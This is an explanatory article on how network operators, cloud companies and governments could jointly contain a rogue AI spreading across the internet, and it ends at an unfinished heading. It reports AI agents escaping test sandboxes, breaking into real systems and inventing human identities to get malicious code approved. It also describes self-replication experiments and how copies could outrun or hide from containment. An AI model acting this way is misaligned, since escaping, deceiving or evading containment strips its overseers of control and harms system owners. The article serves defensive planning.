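# Cross-border coordination to contain a rogue AI on the internet

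## Who would have to act to contain a rogue AI across the internet?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its developers' and users' intentions and outside human control. Containing it means stopping it from spreading, communicating or acting, whether or not anyone destroys it. A single engineer with the right permissions may be able to do this inside one company, but containment across the internet takes many parties because separate organisations own its tens of thousands of networks and nobody runs them all. A program with copies in forty countries also falls under forty legal systems. The companies that carry traffic, the companies that rent out computers, national emergency teams and governments would each control only part of the response.

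Definitions of a rogue AI differ in how severe the loss of control must be. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, counts only cases in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts that wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* because he is planning for catastrophes. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI sets a lower bar, according to Hindustan Times: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The lower bar suits containment better, since responders have to act before anyone knows how hard it will be to regain control. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. The definition above avoids most of that problem because it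 depends on whether people can control the system, not on whether the system has its own aims.

Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralization. A contained AI may survive, but it cannot operate freely. If responders lift their measures before removing the AI, it can operate freely again.

A plausible case begins with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line and a web browser to carry out a long task without a person approving each step. The agent escapes the environment its developer set up, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did during tests in 2026, and obtains passwords and a means of payment. It then rents machines from several cloud companies under false names. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this step in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries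 about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Once the system runs on hardware its developer does not control, the developer cannot switch it off, and whoever pays for the hardware may not know it is there.

The agent can use its rented machines to break into other people's. Many machines are vulnerable, and ordinary criminals have already hijacked millions of them. Jacobs (2025) reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that Google told a US court it had dismantled a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, that had grown from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025.

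Who must act depends heavily on where the model is running. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a machine must hold them to run it. If the hijacked machines only send requests to a large model on one company's servers, that company can stop them all by refusing the requests. If every copy carries its own weights, no single company can stop them all this way. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examines this second arrangement using small models on smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Anthropic expects that defence would require technology manufacturers and internet providers to work together, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a report on the research by the Bulgarian news outlet 24 Chasa.

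### The parts of the internet that responders can act on

An autonomous system is a network that one organisation, such as a telephone company, cloud company or large university, runs under its own policy for exchanging traffic with others. Every machine that others can reach directly has a numerical address, and autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the path and passes it on, until networks around the world have a route to those addresses. No central office approves these announcements. Each network's engineers choose which ones to accept, mostly in line with commercial contracts, so only the people who run a network's neighbours can cut it off from outside.

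Carriers are companies that transport traffic for other networks or the public. Some sell connections to homes and phones, others sell long-distance transport to smaller networks, and the largest do both.

People and programs seldom use numerical addresses directly. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into an address in steps. A root directory points to the registry, which operates the ending .org, and the registry points to the servers responsible for example.org. Registrars sell the names to the public. Makers of malicious software like names because they can change the address behind one at any time. Every infected machine that looks up the name will then connect to the new address, so the name is also a good place to intervene.

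Cloud companies rent out computers by the hour or the second from data centres around the world. A customer with one account can start machines in Frankfurt, São Paulo and Singapore within minutes. The company can stop those machines just as fast, but it cannot stop machines that the same customer has rented from a competitor.

A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, receives reports of attacks, warns those affected and helps them respond. Many countries have a national CSIRT. These teams know whom to call, but they usually own no cables or data centres, and most advise and coordinate more than they give orders.

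### Containment actions, from narrow to broad

The narrowest step is suspending an account. Only the provider that holds the account can do this, and it affects the account's machines in every region. The provider can restore the account in minutes if it has made a mistake, and it keeps the evidence if it freezes the machines without deleting them. Each suspension stops only one account, so an agent with twenty accounts at six companies would still have nineteen.

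Revoking credentials goes a little further. Whoever issued a password, access key or certificate can invalidate it, which shuts out every copy of the program that relies on it, wherever it runs. This is harder to undo cleanly, because the issuer must hand out new credentials and legitimate services that used the old ones stop working in the meantime. However, open sessions sometimes continue, and a program that had enough access may have created more keys for itself.

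Sinkholing takes the domain names or IP addresses that malicious code contacts and points them to a server that defenders run. For a domain name, the registry or registrar makes the change, often under a court order. Infected machines then connect to the defenders' server, which shows where the infections are. The registry or registrar can reverse the change by restoring the record, though DNS servers around the world may keep returning the defenders' address for some hours. Sinkholing does not work against a program whose copies find each other without domain names.

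Any network can null-route an address, which means telling its own routers to discard all traffic to or from it. Engineers can apply or lift the instruction within minutes. But this blocks only traffic that crosses that network, so a dozen carriers must act to achieve what one cloud company could do at the source. Null-routing can also cut off bystanders, because many customers of a cloud or mobile company can share a single address.

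Carriers and companies can target the program's method of spreading by filtering a type of traffic, which requires no list of infected machines. For example, they can set their routers to drop all connections to a remote-control function that the program exploits. Each network must install its own filters. Each filter is easy to remove, though administrators who installed them in a hurry tend to forget some. The filters also cut off legitimate users of the function, and if the program hides inside ordinary encrypted web traffic, a filter cannot distinguish it from shopping or banking.

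Refusing to exchange traffic with a network cuts off all its customers, whether or not they are involved. Each neighbouring network decides for itself, and the measure works only if all of them take part, because traffic can reroute through any neighbour that stays connected. Restoring the link is technically quick, but repairing the contracts and the other network's goodwill may take longer.

The broadest of these steps is disconnecting a cable. A carrier can switch off the equipment at either end and switch it on again the same day, whereas a severed undersea cable needs a repair ship and often takes weeks to fix. A government can order the equipment on its own territory switched off. Neither method stops a program that already has copies on both sides of the cable. Gruetzemacher's scale of measures goes further, to shutting down power supplies.

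None of these steps removes the program from an infected machine, and experience with ordinary botnets suggests that this is a serious limitation. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running a botnet that had knocked the social network X offline. The authorities had not fixed the weakness in the devices, and Jacobs reports that rival operators soon took over up to 95,000 of the freed machines. One group, Aisuru, captured more than a quarter of them.

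### Why the question is put in hours

Some arithmetic shows what delay costs. If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of one hour, a twelve-hour delay means 4,096 times as many copies. With a doubling time of two days it means about 19% more. Incomplete containment follows the same rule. If responders remove 99% of the copies, the remaining 1% regains the old number after about 6.6 doublings, which is less than seven hours in the fast case and about thirteen days in the slow one. (Both figures assume that the program does not run out of machines to infect.)

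The limited evidence on AI programs that spread by themselves suggests the slow case. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices. An experimental AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, took about five days to infect half of a test network, according to Gizmodo, because it had to probe for a way into each new device. The researchers who built it expect that time to shrink as devices and models improve.

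The case for acting within hours rests mainly on rented machines rather than household devices, because an agent can start rented machines in minutes, and on damage that may be complete before anyone counts the copies. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lasted roughly two and a half days, and Hindustan Times dates OpenAI's first detection of suspicious activity to six days after it ended. Delay also gives an agent time to adapt. An agent that loses one cloud account can move to another while lawyers at the second company are still reading the request. According to 24 Chasa, Zhou and Freeman's team found that when new copies received records of what earlier ones had tried, their success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. If the first carrier acts on Monday and the last on Thursday, surviving copies may have three days to adjust.

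### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known warning of the danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or as early as March 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent speed and that the swarm is as misaligned (as far from what its makers intended) as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but considerably more capable.

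Several specialists blame the 2026 incidents at least partly on carelessness. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the agents did what their training rewarded and that "the security of those sandboxes was extremely lax" (a sandbox is a sealed environment for testing software). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Anthropic's own cases support this view. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not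 have to break out, and that their instructions said they were in a simulation. Carelessness explains the OpenAI case less completely, because OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Better test environments would make escapes rarer, but they would not help responders once a capable agent had got out by some other route.

John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hürriyet Daily News that a takeover was "completely unrealistic" because the cleverest models need massive data centres, which few places in the world can host. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security experts who say that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored network would attract attention. When the safety group Palisade tested whether models could copy themselves by hacking, its director, Jeffrey Ladish, said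 that soon no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports the response of Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who said the test systems were like "soft jelly" compared with a real company's.

Zhou and Freeman wrote their October 2026 post partly to answer the point about data centres, and it does so to some extent. Their team ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) across fifteen television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, which is nearly six minutes for a hundred words. In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread a program across all eight machines of a small network in four trials out of five. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that the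 researchers had deliberately left the machines' remote-control function open, and that GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model while itself running on a separate server, which defenders could have switched off. No model small enough for the devices managed the whole sequence alone. Zhou and Freeman think that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate.

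Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the likelihood unknown, though not zero. That seems about right for a takeover of the entire internet, which nobody has shown to be feasible. But a plan is needed even if a takeover on that scale never happens. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) points out that disrupting a few widely used providers could hurt banking, aviation and business communications. If a few thousand copies spread across several clouds and countries, no single company or government could reach them all.

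### Seven conditions for joint action

For a joint response to such a case to succeed, the people involved would have to do seven things.

1. Detect. Someone must notice the program and recognise it as something other than a routine break-in. The first to see it may be a victim with no idea that an AI is involved.
2. Attribute. Responders need to know which model is running, whose it is and whether a person is directing it, because a developer can cut off a model on its own servers and can do very little about weights that have left them.
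3. Reach the right people. The warning has to get to the engineers who can change the routers, names and accounts in question, in several time zones, possibly on a Sunday.
4. Authenticate. Those engineers must be able to check that the request is genuine. During a British government test in 2026, Techdirt reports, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code.
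5. Clear the law. Each party needs authority to act under the rules of its own country, and some will want protection from customers whom they cut off by mistake.
6. Act. The measures must take effect close enough together that the program cannot move from the networks that have acted to those that have not.
7. Confirm. Somebody has to check that the copies have stopped everywhere and decide when to lift the measures. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under containment may leave dormant clones on scattered devices, so a quiet network is weak evidence that the program has gone.

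## Why can no single government isolate the network?

A government that could switch off the whole internet by itself could skip most of those seven steps. It would not have to find each copy of the program, convince foreign engineers or wait for another country's courts. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US policy research institute RAND, examined whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice, and concluded that an attempt would probably fail.

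Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity and the US government so gravely that heavy damage to everyone else's computers may be acceptable. He considers only measures that might work worldwide, not local ones such as cutting power to one data centre, so his negative result does not count against narrow steps such as suspending an account. He examines three ways to shut down the internet, which a government could combine: manipulating BGP, disabling DNS, and physically disconnecting cables and exchanges.

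### Withdrawing the routes

A network drops off the internet when no other network has a route to it. According to *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026), when a neighbour withdraws a route, a router adopts the best route its other neighbours have offered and announces that one instead. It passes on the withdrawal only if it has no alternative. When one carrier withdraws its routes, most traffic therefore moves to another carrier.

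Vermeer therefore considers what would happen if the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, all acted at once. These networks reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with each other for free. If they all withdrew their routes together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also reject new routes while continuing to announce old ones, so traffic would keep flowing into networks that no longer delivered it. A fault at the US carrier CenturyLink had a similar effect in 2020.

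To isolate the network on purpose, the US government would need to control nearly every Tier 1 carrier at once. There is no official list of these carriers, but Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. Arelion is Swedish, NTT is Japanese and Deutsche Telekom is German. If the government could compel only the American carriers, he writes, it might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but copies of the AI elsewhere would keep running.

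Thousands of smaller networks also carry traffic for others. A weekly count posted on 17 October 2026 to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list for network engineers shows 79,532 autonomous systems in the global routing table for IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. Of these, 11,176 carry other networks' traffic. The table below divides them among the five regional registries, which hand out blocks of addresses and autonomous system numbers.

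| Region | Registry and its seat | Networks announcing addresses | Networks carrying others' traffic | Share of announced addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East, parts of Central Asia | RIPE NCC, Amsterdam | 29,939 | 4,063 | 24% |
| North America, parts of the Caribbean | ARIN, Virginia | 19,533 | 1,930 | 43% |
| Asia-Pacific | APNIC, Brisbane | 15,456 | 2,033 | 24% |
| Latin America, parts of the Caribbean | LACNIC, Montevideo | 11,534 | 2,603 | 5% |
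| Africa | AFRINIC, Mauritius | 2,096 | 382 | 3% |

North America has 43% of the addresses but only about one in six of the networks that carry others' traffic. Télécom SudParis' *world asn by number* lists the United States with 26.3% of all assigned autonomous system numbers, followed by Brazil with 7.4%, China with 5.4%, India with 5.1% and Russia with 4.7%. Hurricane Electric's *Countries with ASNs* lists holders in 243 countries and territories. Vermeer's total of roughly 200,000 autonomous systems is too high, since the Télécom SudParis figures imply about 123,500 assigned numbers, many of them unused. But the lower total does little to help a government acting alone, because about three-quarters of the numbers belong to organisations outside the United States.

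Vermeer also considers whether the cryptography that protects routing offers a quicker way to isolate the network. The regional registries issue certificates showing who holds which addresses, and someone who controlled the registries' keys could make legitimate routes look false. He doubts this would affect many networks, because it exploits BGPSec, a little-used system for signing every step of a route. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested BGPSec.

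A simpler check has spread much further. It verifies only that the network at the start of a route is entitled to announce the route's addresses. In the October count, 55% of routes had a matching signed record. Deleting a network's record would not cut it off, because networks generally accept routes without one, which make up about 45% of the total. To cut the network off, its registry would have to sign a false record, and the US government has jurisdiction over one of the five registries. Even then, only networks that run the check would reject the route.

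Even a coordinated withdrawal by all the Tier 1 carriers would leave gaps. Vermeer expects monitoring systems to detect the anomaly and probably trigger automatic rollback or filtering. Smaller networks could still exchange traffic directly, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through machines it controlled. According to Huston, a router that falls behind on updates may drop some of them, and because BGP doesn't periodically refresh its information, the router can go on advertising routes that no longer exist. No one could check from a single place whether the withdrawal had worked, because every network has a different version of the routing table. Huston finds that the number of routes varies by about 50,000 among the networks that supply data to the two main monitoring projects.

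The damage to everyone else would be severe. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that depend on the internet. People would also have to organise the clean-up of infected machines without using the internet.

### Disabling the name system

DNS looks easier for one government to control. Twelve organisations run the thirteen root servers at the top of the directory, and nine of the organisations are American. Three of the nine are parts of the US government: NASA's Ames Research Center, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Army Research Laboratory. The other six are Verisign (which runs two of the servers), Cogent, ICANN, the Internet Systems Consortium, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California. Robtex's *DNS Root Servers* names the three foreign operators as Netnod in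 Sweden, RIPE NCC and Japan's WIDE Project. Vermeer thinks DNS might be the more tractable target because the foreign operators are all in allied countries.

A computer looking up a name needs an answer from only one root server. If the US government shut down all nine American operators, three of the thirteen servers would keep working. Each "server" is also many machines that share an address, and the network sends each query to a nearby one. Make Tech Easier, citing the operators' own count, reports 2,003 machines or clusters worldwide on 11 August 2026. The operators also vary their software, hardware and working methods so that no single failure takes down all of them, according to the *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026). This variety would protect the system against any attacker, including a government, that tried to exploit a single flaw.

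Even if all twelve root server operators stopped, most lookups would continue for a while, because internet providers' servers keep copies of earlier answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, though administrators could postpone this by loading a saved copy of the root file. A day is too long to wait when the agent is on rented machines.

A DNS outage would hurt people more than the AI. Websites, email and many business systems would stop working for anyone who did not know the numerical addresses, including many of the engineers trying to respond. "DNS is a solution to a human problem," Vermeer writes, and a clever AI may hardly need it because a program can store the addresses it uses.

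### Disconnecting cables and exchanges

The remaining method is to unplug the equipment. Many networks connect to swap traffic at sites called internet exchange points. Vermeer cites the Internet Society, which reports more than 1,500 active exchanges, and PeeringDB, a directory that networks maintain themselves, which lists just over 1,000 with more than one network connected. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. More than 600 cables were active or planned in early 2025, and they come ashore at well over a thousand landing points.

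Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale because thousands of people would have to unplug cables at hundreds of sites. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But four of the five major exchanges he names are in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London. Only Ashburn, in Virginia's Loudoun County, is in the United States. He also cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the county's data centres in 2016. That estimate is old and, even if it was right, much of the traffic could take another path.

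The effect of cutting a few sites depends on the country. On 7 July 2025, a fire at the Ramses telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people and badly disrupted Egypt's internet service. Huston notes that it also temporarily halted trading on the stock exchange. In January 2011, Egypt's government deliberately disconnected nearly the whole country for about five days by ordering the main providers to shut down. So a government can often isolate its own territory if few companies control the links, though doing so is very disruptive. Copies of a rogue AI inside the country would keep running, and copies outside would be unaffected.

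Direct links between companies, private cables, satellites, and networks within each country would survive an attack on the large exchanges. Vermeer expects traffic to slow but not stop. A rogue AI might not need much of the lost capacity. A model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, is about 13 gigabytes. A link of ten megabits per second, slow by modern standards, would carry it in about three hours. Messages between copies already running would need far less capacity.

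### Vermeer's last resorts and his conclusions

Vermeer also considers an option that does not depend on controlling the network: exploding nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that a single blast would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings, including data centres, might shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

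The other option is to release AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Defenders could run such a program on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. But a hunter independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative.

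Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Governments should plan and coordinate with partners before a crisis, because advance agreement would make quick local and national responses possible. Prevention matters most, since there may be no good remedy afterwards. He presents the paper as a preliminary study. He supports coordination by showing that acting alone would probably fail, but he does not test whether acting together would succeed.

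### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

In 2022 Ukraine asked the internet's coordinating bodies to cut off Russia. On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the California non-profit that coordinates the root of the DNS. He asked it to revoke .ru and the other domain endings used in Russia, help cancel the security certificates of websites under them, and shut down the root servers on Russian territory. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, which registers IP addresses for Europe and Russia, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses.

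ICANN and RIPE NCC both refused within two weeks. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied on 2 March that his organisation had to stay neutral and that its mission did not include punishing or sanctioning parts of the internet. He also said that ICANN lacked the authority, because international policy did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, independent operators ran the root servers, and other companies issued the certificates. He warned that cutting Russians off would keep them from reliable information and damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC's board said that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication.

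Neutrality would be a weaker objection in the case of a rogue AI, because containing a program nobody controls does not mean taking sides between two countries. But ICANN would still have no rule that lets it revoke a whole country's names in an emergency, and most of the people affected would have nothing to do with the program. RIPE NCC also has less power than it appears to have. It keeps the register of addresses but does not run other companies' routers, so Russian networks could have kept using their addresses wherever neighbouring networks still accepted the routes.

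Two American carriers then voluntarily cut ties with Russia. Cogent began disconnecting Russian customers on 4 March, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, said he did not want anyone to use the company's network for cyberattacks. Lumen, formerly CenturyLink, announced a few days later that it was leaving, citing the risk of action by the Russian state. Both had been major suppliers of international connections to Russian networks.

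Russia stayed online after the two carriers left. Its large networks already bought capacity from several foreign carriers, so their traffic moved to the remaining ones, which left less spare capacity. BGP reroutes traffic this way when a route disappears. The carriers were not trying to isolate Russia, but their departures show that two large carriers can do little to cut off a country while their competitors stay connected.

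### How far American companies extend Washington's reach

The US government might not need to control the network if it could give orders to the companies that the network's users depend on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about three-fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, by most market estimates. Huston calculates that Amazon's main network announces 4.97% of IPv4 addresses in use, more than any other network except the US Defense Department's. Nvidia, another American company, designs most of the advanced chips that AI models run on.

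CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* reports that these chips are in limited supply and subject to export restrictions, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas told CBS News that limited computing power also holds back criminals who want to misuse AI. If a dangerous model can run only in large data centres, an order to a few American companies might stop much of it.

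A US order to isolate the network could reach well beyond US territory. It would cover the machines that American cloud companies run abroad and foreign users of models that American developers host. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, can redirect any .com name, and American carriers can filter traffic on their networks abroad. Some of these companies would also have to consider whether the law where the machines are located allowed them to comply.

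The order would not reach companies that answer to other governments. China has its own large cloud providers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and an agent could rent machines from Hetzner in Germany or OVHcloud in France. The order also would not reach most hardware that American firms have already sold. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, so it could not turn off chips in someone else's data centre, including smuggled ones.

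Home devices are even harder for a single government to reach. They connect through local providers, which are spread across many countries. In RIPE's October count, the ten networks that announced the most separate blocks of addresses belonged to companies and institutions in eight countries: the United States, China, Mexico, Spain, India, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Australia. Only two of the ten were American, Amazon and the cable company Cox. If small models on television boxes become as capable as Zhou and Freeman expect, control over cloud companies and advanced chips will matter less.

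As a rough calculation, suppose American clouds held 60% of a program's copies, in line with their share of cloud spending, and stopped them all at once. The remaining 40% would need about 1.3 doublings to regain the original number, which would take 79 minutes if the copies doubled every hour, or just over two and a half days if they doubled every two days. The new copies would also be harder for Washington to stop, because they would be running on foreign clouds, home devices and hardware whose owners had no contract with an American company.

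## How do network operators coordinate in an emergency?

Engineers at competing network operators have helped each other through emergencies for decades, mostly through mailing lists, phone calls and personal contacts. This lets them coordinate across networks that no single government can command, though no treaty or contract obliges anyone to respond.

### The closed lists

The best-known channel was NSP-SEC (network service provider security). It was a trust community, a closed group whose members vouch for one another and therefore act on each other's word. The organisers launched it in September 2002 with a message archived by the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG, 2002). They limited it to people actively working to stop attacks, which meant no press "and (hopefully) none of the 'bad guys.'"

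To join the NSP-SEC mailing list, an applicant had to work in security for a carrier, a large content company or a similar network, and had to be able to log into a router and block an attack, or tell someone else to. Two members had to vouch for the applicant, at least one of them from another company. The moderators then sent the applicant's details to the whole list, and members had 48 hours to object. Members promised to act on what they read, not to profit from it, and not to pass it on without the sender's permission, even to colleagues. The moderators re-checked members from time to time, since people change jobs. Streiner defended this vetting on NANOG's open list, arguing that someone with sensitive information about an attack needs to know it will reach people who can act on it and keep it quiet.

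Requests could be very simple. *Slow distributed SSH scan, list of IPs* (Jaeger, 2009), posted on 30 October 2009, listed the addresses of machines that were slowly probing other computers' remote-login services. Jaeger sorted them by the network responsible, so that engineers at Verizon, Telstra in Australia or the French research network could find their own entries. He thanked the engineers in advance for "stomping" the machines.

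The NSP-SEC mailing list no longer exists. Barry Greene, one of its leading figures, wrote on 10 January 2025 that many members were retiring and nobody had time to run it (quoted in Fraizer, 2025, *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*). In the same discussion, Greene (2025) said that most of the old members now use other closed groups, which he did not name. He advised newcomers to apply to the network security group of FIRST, the worldwide association of incident-response teams, or to participate actively in NANOG's security sessions.

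FIRST's group dates from 2022. People who had attended a routing-security tutorial at FIRST's Dublin conference proposed it the next day, according to the Internet Society's *Welcoming the New FIRST NetSec Special Interest Group*. It had about 50 people in 2024, according to Friaças's *NETSEC-SIG @FIRST*, and its chairs came from Austria, Portugal, Japan, the United States and Estonia. The group is still active, and FIRST's 2026 news feed lists residential proxies (software installed on ordinary consumer devices) among the group's recent topics. ASN-SEC, a sister to the old list, has almost the same rules but admits no researchers and at most two people per network. Its membership is hidden, so outsiders cannot tell how many people use it.

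### Open forums, hotline phones and contact lists

NANOG's mailing list and meetings are open to anyone, as are those of its counterparts in other regions, such as RIPE in Europe and the Middle East and APRICOT in the Asia-Pacific. Operators can use the open lists to find out quickly whether other networks have the same problem, but an attacker can read them too.

A faster way to reach a stranger is the INOC-DBA hotline, which Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, has run since 2002. The name means "inter-NOC dial-by-ASN", where a NOC is a network operations centre and an ASN is an autonomous system's number. Dialling a network's number rings a group of phones that the network has chosen, so the caller does not need to know the company's name or get past a receptionist (Upadhaya, *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System*). By 2015, however, the system could not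 add new users until a replacement was finished, Todd (2015) wrote for Packet Clearing House in *PCH.net questions and thoughts*. Bob Evans, a network executive who had started the discussion, said that his phone had never rung and that nobody had answered the few times he needed to call.

The hotline has lasted best in Latin America. In August 2026, CERT.br's *Contact Information for Brazilian CSIRTs* still listed hotline numbers for several teams. CERT.br, Brazil's national team, listed one for itself, although it did not accept incident reports by ordinary telephone. The directory does not show whether anyone answers these numbers.

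Most engineers who need a contact at an unfamiliar network look in PeeringDB. Evans complained that its entries were often out of date and that contacts were slow to call back. In 2022 Radu Anghel and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology used PeeringDB's technical contacts to invite more than 2,500 operators to a survey. Roughly one in nine took part, though engineers who ignored the survey might still answer a call about an attack.

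MANRS, the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, is a set of public commitments that any network can apply to join. Members promise to filter out false routes from their customers, block traffic with forged source addresses, keep their contact details current and publish which addresses they announce. MANRS (2026) held community meetings during the year, and the Internet Society's *Call to Action* describes a review of the operators' commitments, with drafts due in the third quarter. The existing commitments are about prevention, and although members must publish a working contact, they have not promised to do what a caller asks.

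### How a null-route request passes between networks

Operators designed their quickest tools for floods of junk traffic from many machines at once, known as distributed denial-of-service attacks. The usual remedy is remotely triggered blackholing, in which one network asks another to null-route an address. It works like this:

1. An engineer at the victim's network sees a flood aimed at one address and filling the links that all its customers share.
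2. The engineer announces a BGP route for that single address to the carrier upstream, with a marking that asks the carrier to discard the traffic.
3. The carrier's router checks that the address belongs to a block the neighbour may announce, and that the two companies have agreed to use the marking.
4. The carrier's routers discard everything sent to that address as it enters their network. They also label the route so that it does not spread to other networks.
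5. When the flood ends, the victim's network withdraws the route and the carrier delivers traffic again.

Once the companies have set this up, steps 2 to 4 take seconds and need no phone call. Each carrier used to have its own marking, which was awkward in a crisis. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016), also known as RFC 7999, defined one marking for everybody. Each operator still chooses whether to honour it, and a router should ignore it unless configured to obey it. King and colleagues insist on the check in step 3 because otherwise an attacker could add the marking to other people's addresses and knock them offline.

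Blackholing discards legitimate traffic along with the junk, so in a sense it completes the attack. The victim accepts this to protect everyone else on the network. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules* (Loibl, Hares and colleagues, RFC 8955) defines Flowspec, a more selective method that sends filtering rules over BGP. A rule can, for example, block only replies from time servers to one address, a common kind of junk traffic. The victim's website would then stay reachable, though its machines might stop getting the correct time. Routers pass on these rules about as fast as routes, but a rule works only where an operator has chosen to accept it.

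Flowspec can also cause outages. In 2020, a faulty Flowspec rule stopped CenturyLink's routers from keeping up their BGP connections, and the outage lasted about five hours.

Both methods normally involve only neighbouring networks. The free Unwanted Traffic Removal Service (UTRS), run by the American security company Team Cymru, extends blackholing to networks that aren't neighbours. Members keep a BGP connection to Team Cymru's server. When a member announces an address to be blackholed, the server checks that the address is registered to that member and forwards the request to all the others. *VoIP Provider DDoSes* (Compton, 2021), by an engineer at the US cable company Charter, recommended UTRS to telephone companies under attack as a way to sacrifice one address and save the rest of the network. According to Team Cymru's *DDoS Mitigation*, UTRS has more than 1,300 member operators and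 updates arrive within seconds.

Some networks that receive blocking requests don't act on them. Anghel, Zhauniarovich and Gañán (2024), in *Who's Got My Back?*, measured this by announcing one of their own addresses to UTRS for blocking and keeping another as a control. They then sent test messages from both addresses to about 68,000 networks a week for ten weeks. If a network's reply reached the control address but not the announced one, that network or another along the path was discarding the traffic, and they used the paths to work out which. They found 562 networks that blocked in every round, less than 1% of those active at the time. Single rounds found between 1,225 and 1,582, so 562 is a cautious figure. UTRS does not check whether members block or penalise those that don't.

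Members also seldom ask for help. APNIC's *The use of UTRS in combating DDoS attacks* (2023), by an overlapping team, found that only 124 networks made requests during six months in 2022 and 2023, nearly all for single addresses. About a fifth of the announcements lasted less than five minutes. The researchers think operators treat UTRS as a last resort because it cuts off the victim completely.

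All these tools are much less useful against a rogue AI than they first appear, because a network can normally request blocking only for addresses it is entitled to announce. Flowspec has a similar check. *Revised Validation Procedure for BGP Flow Specifications* (Uttaro, Alcaide and colleagues) says that a rule must come from the same source as the best route to the address it protects. A cooperative hosting company would not need these tools, because it could just switch off the machines running the AI. If the company ignored every warning, nobody else could use the tools to have its addresses blocked. Responders would have to go back to mailing lists and phone calls to persuade carriers, one at a time, to install their own blocks.

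### Slammer, January 2003

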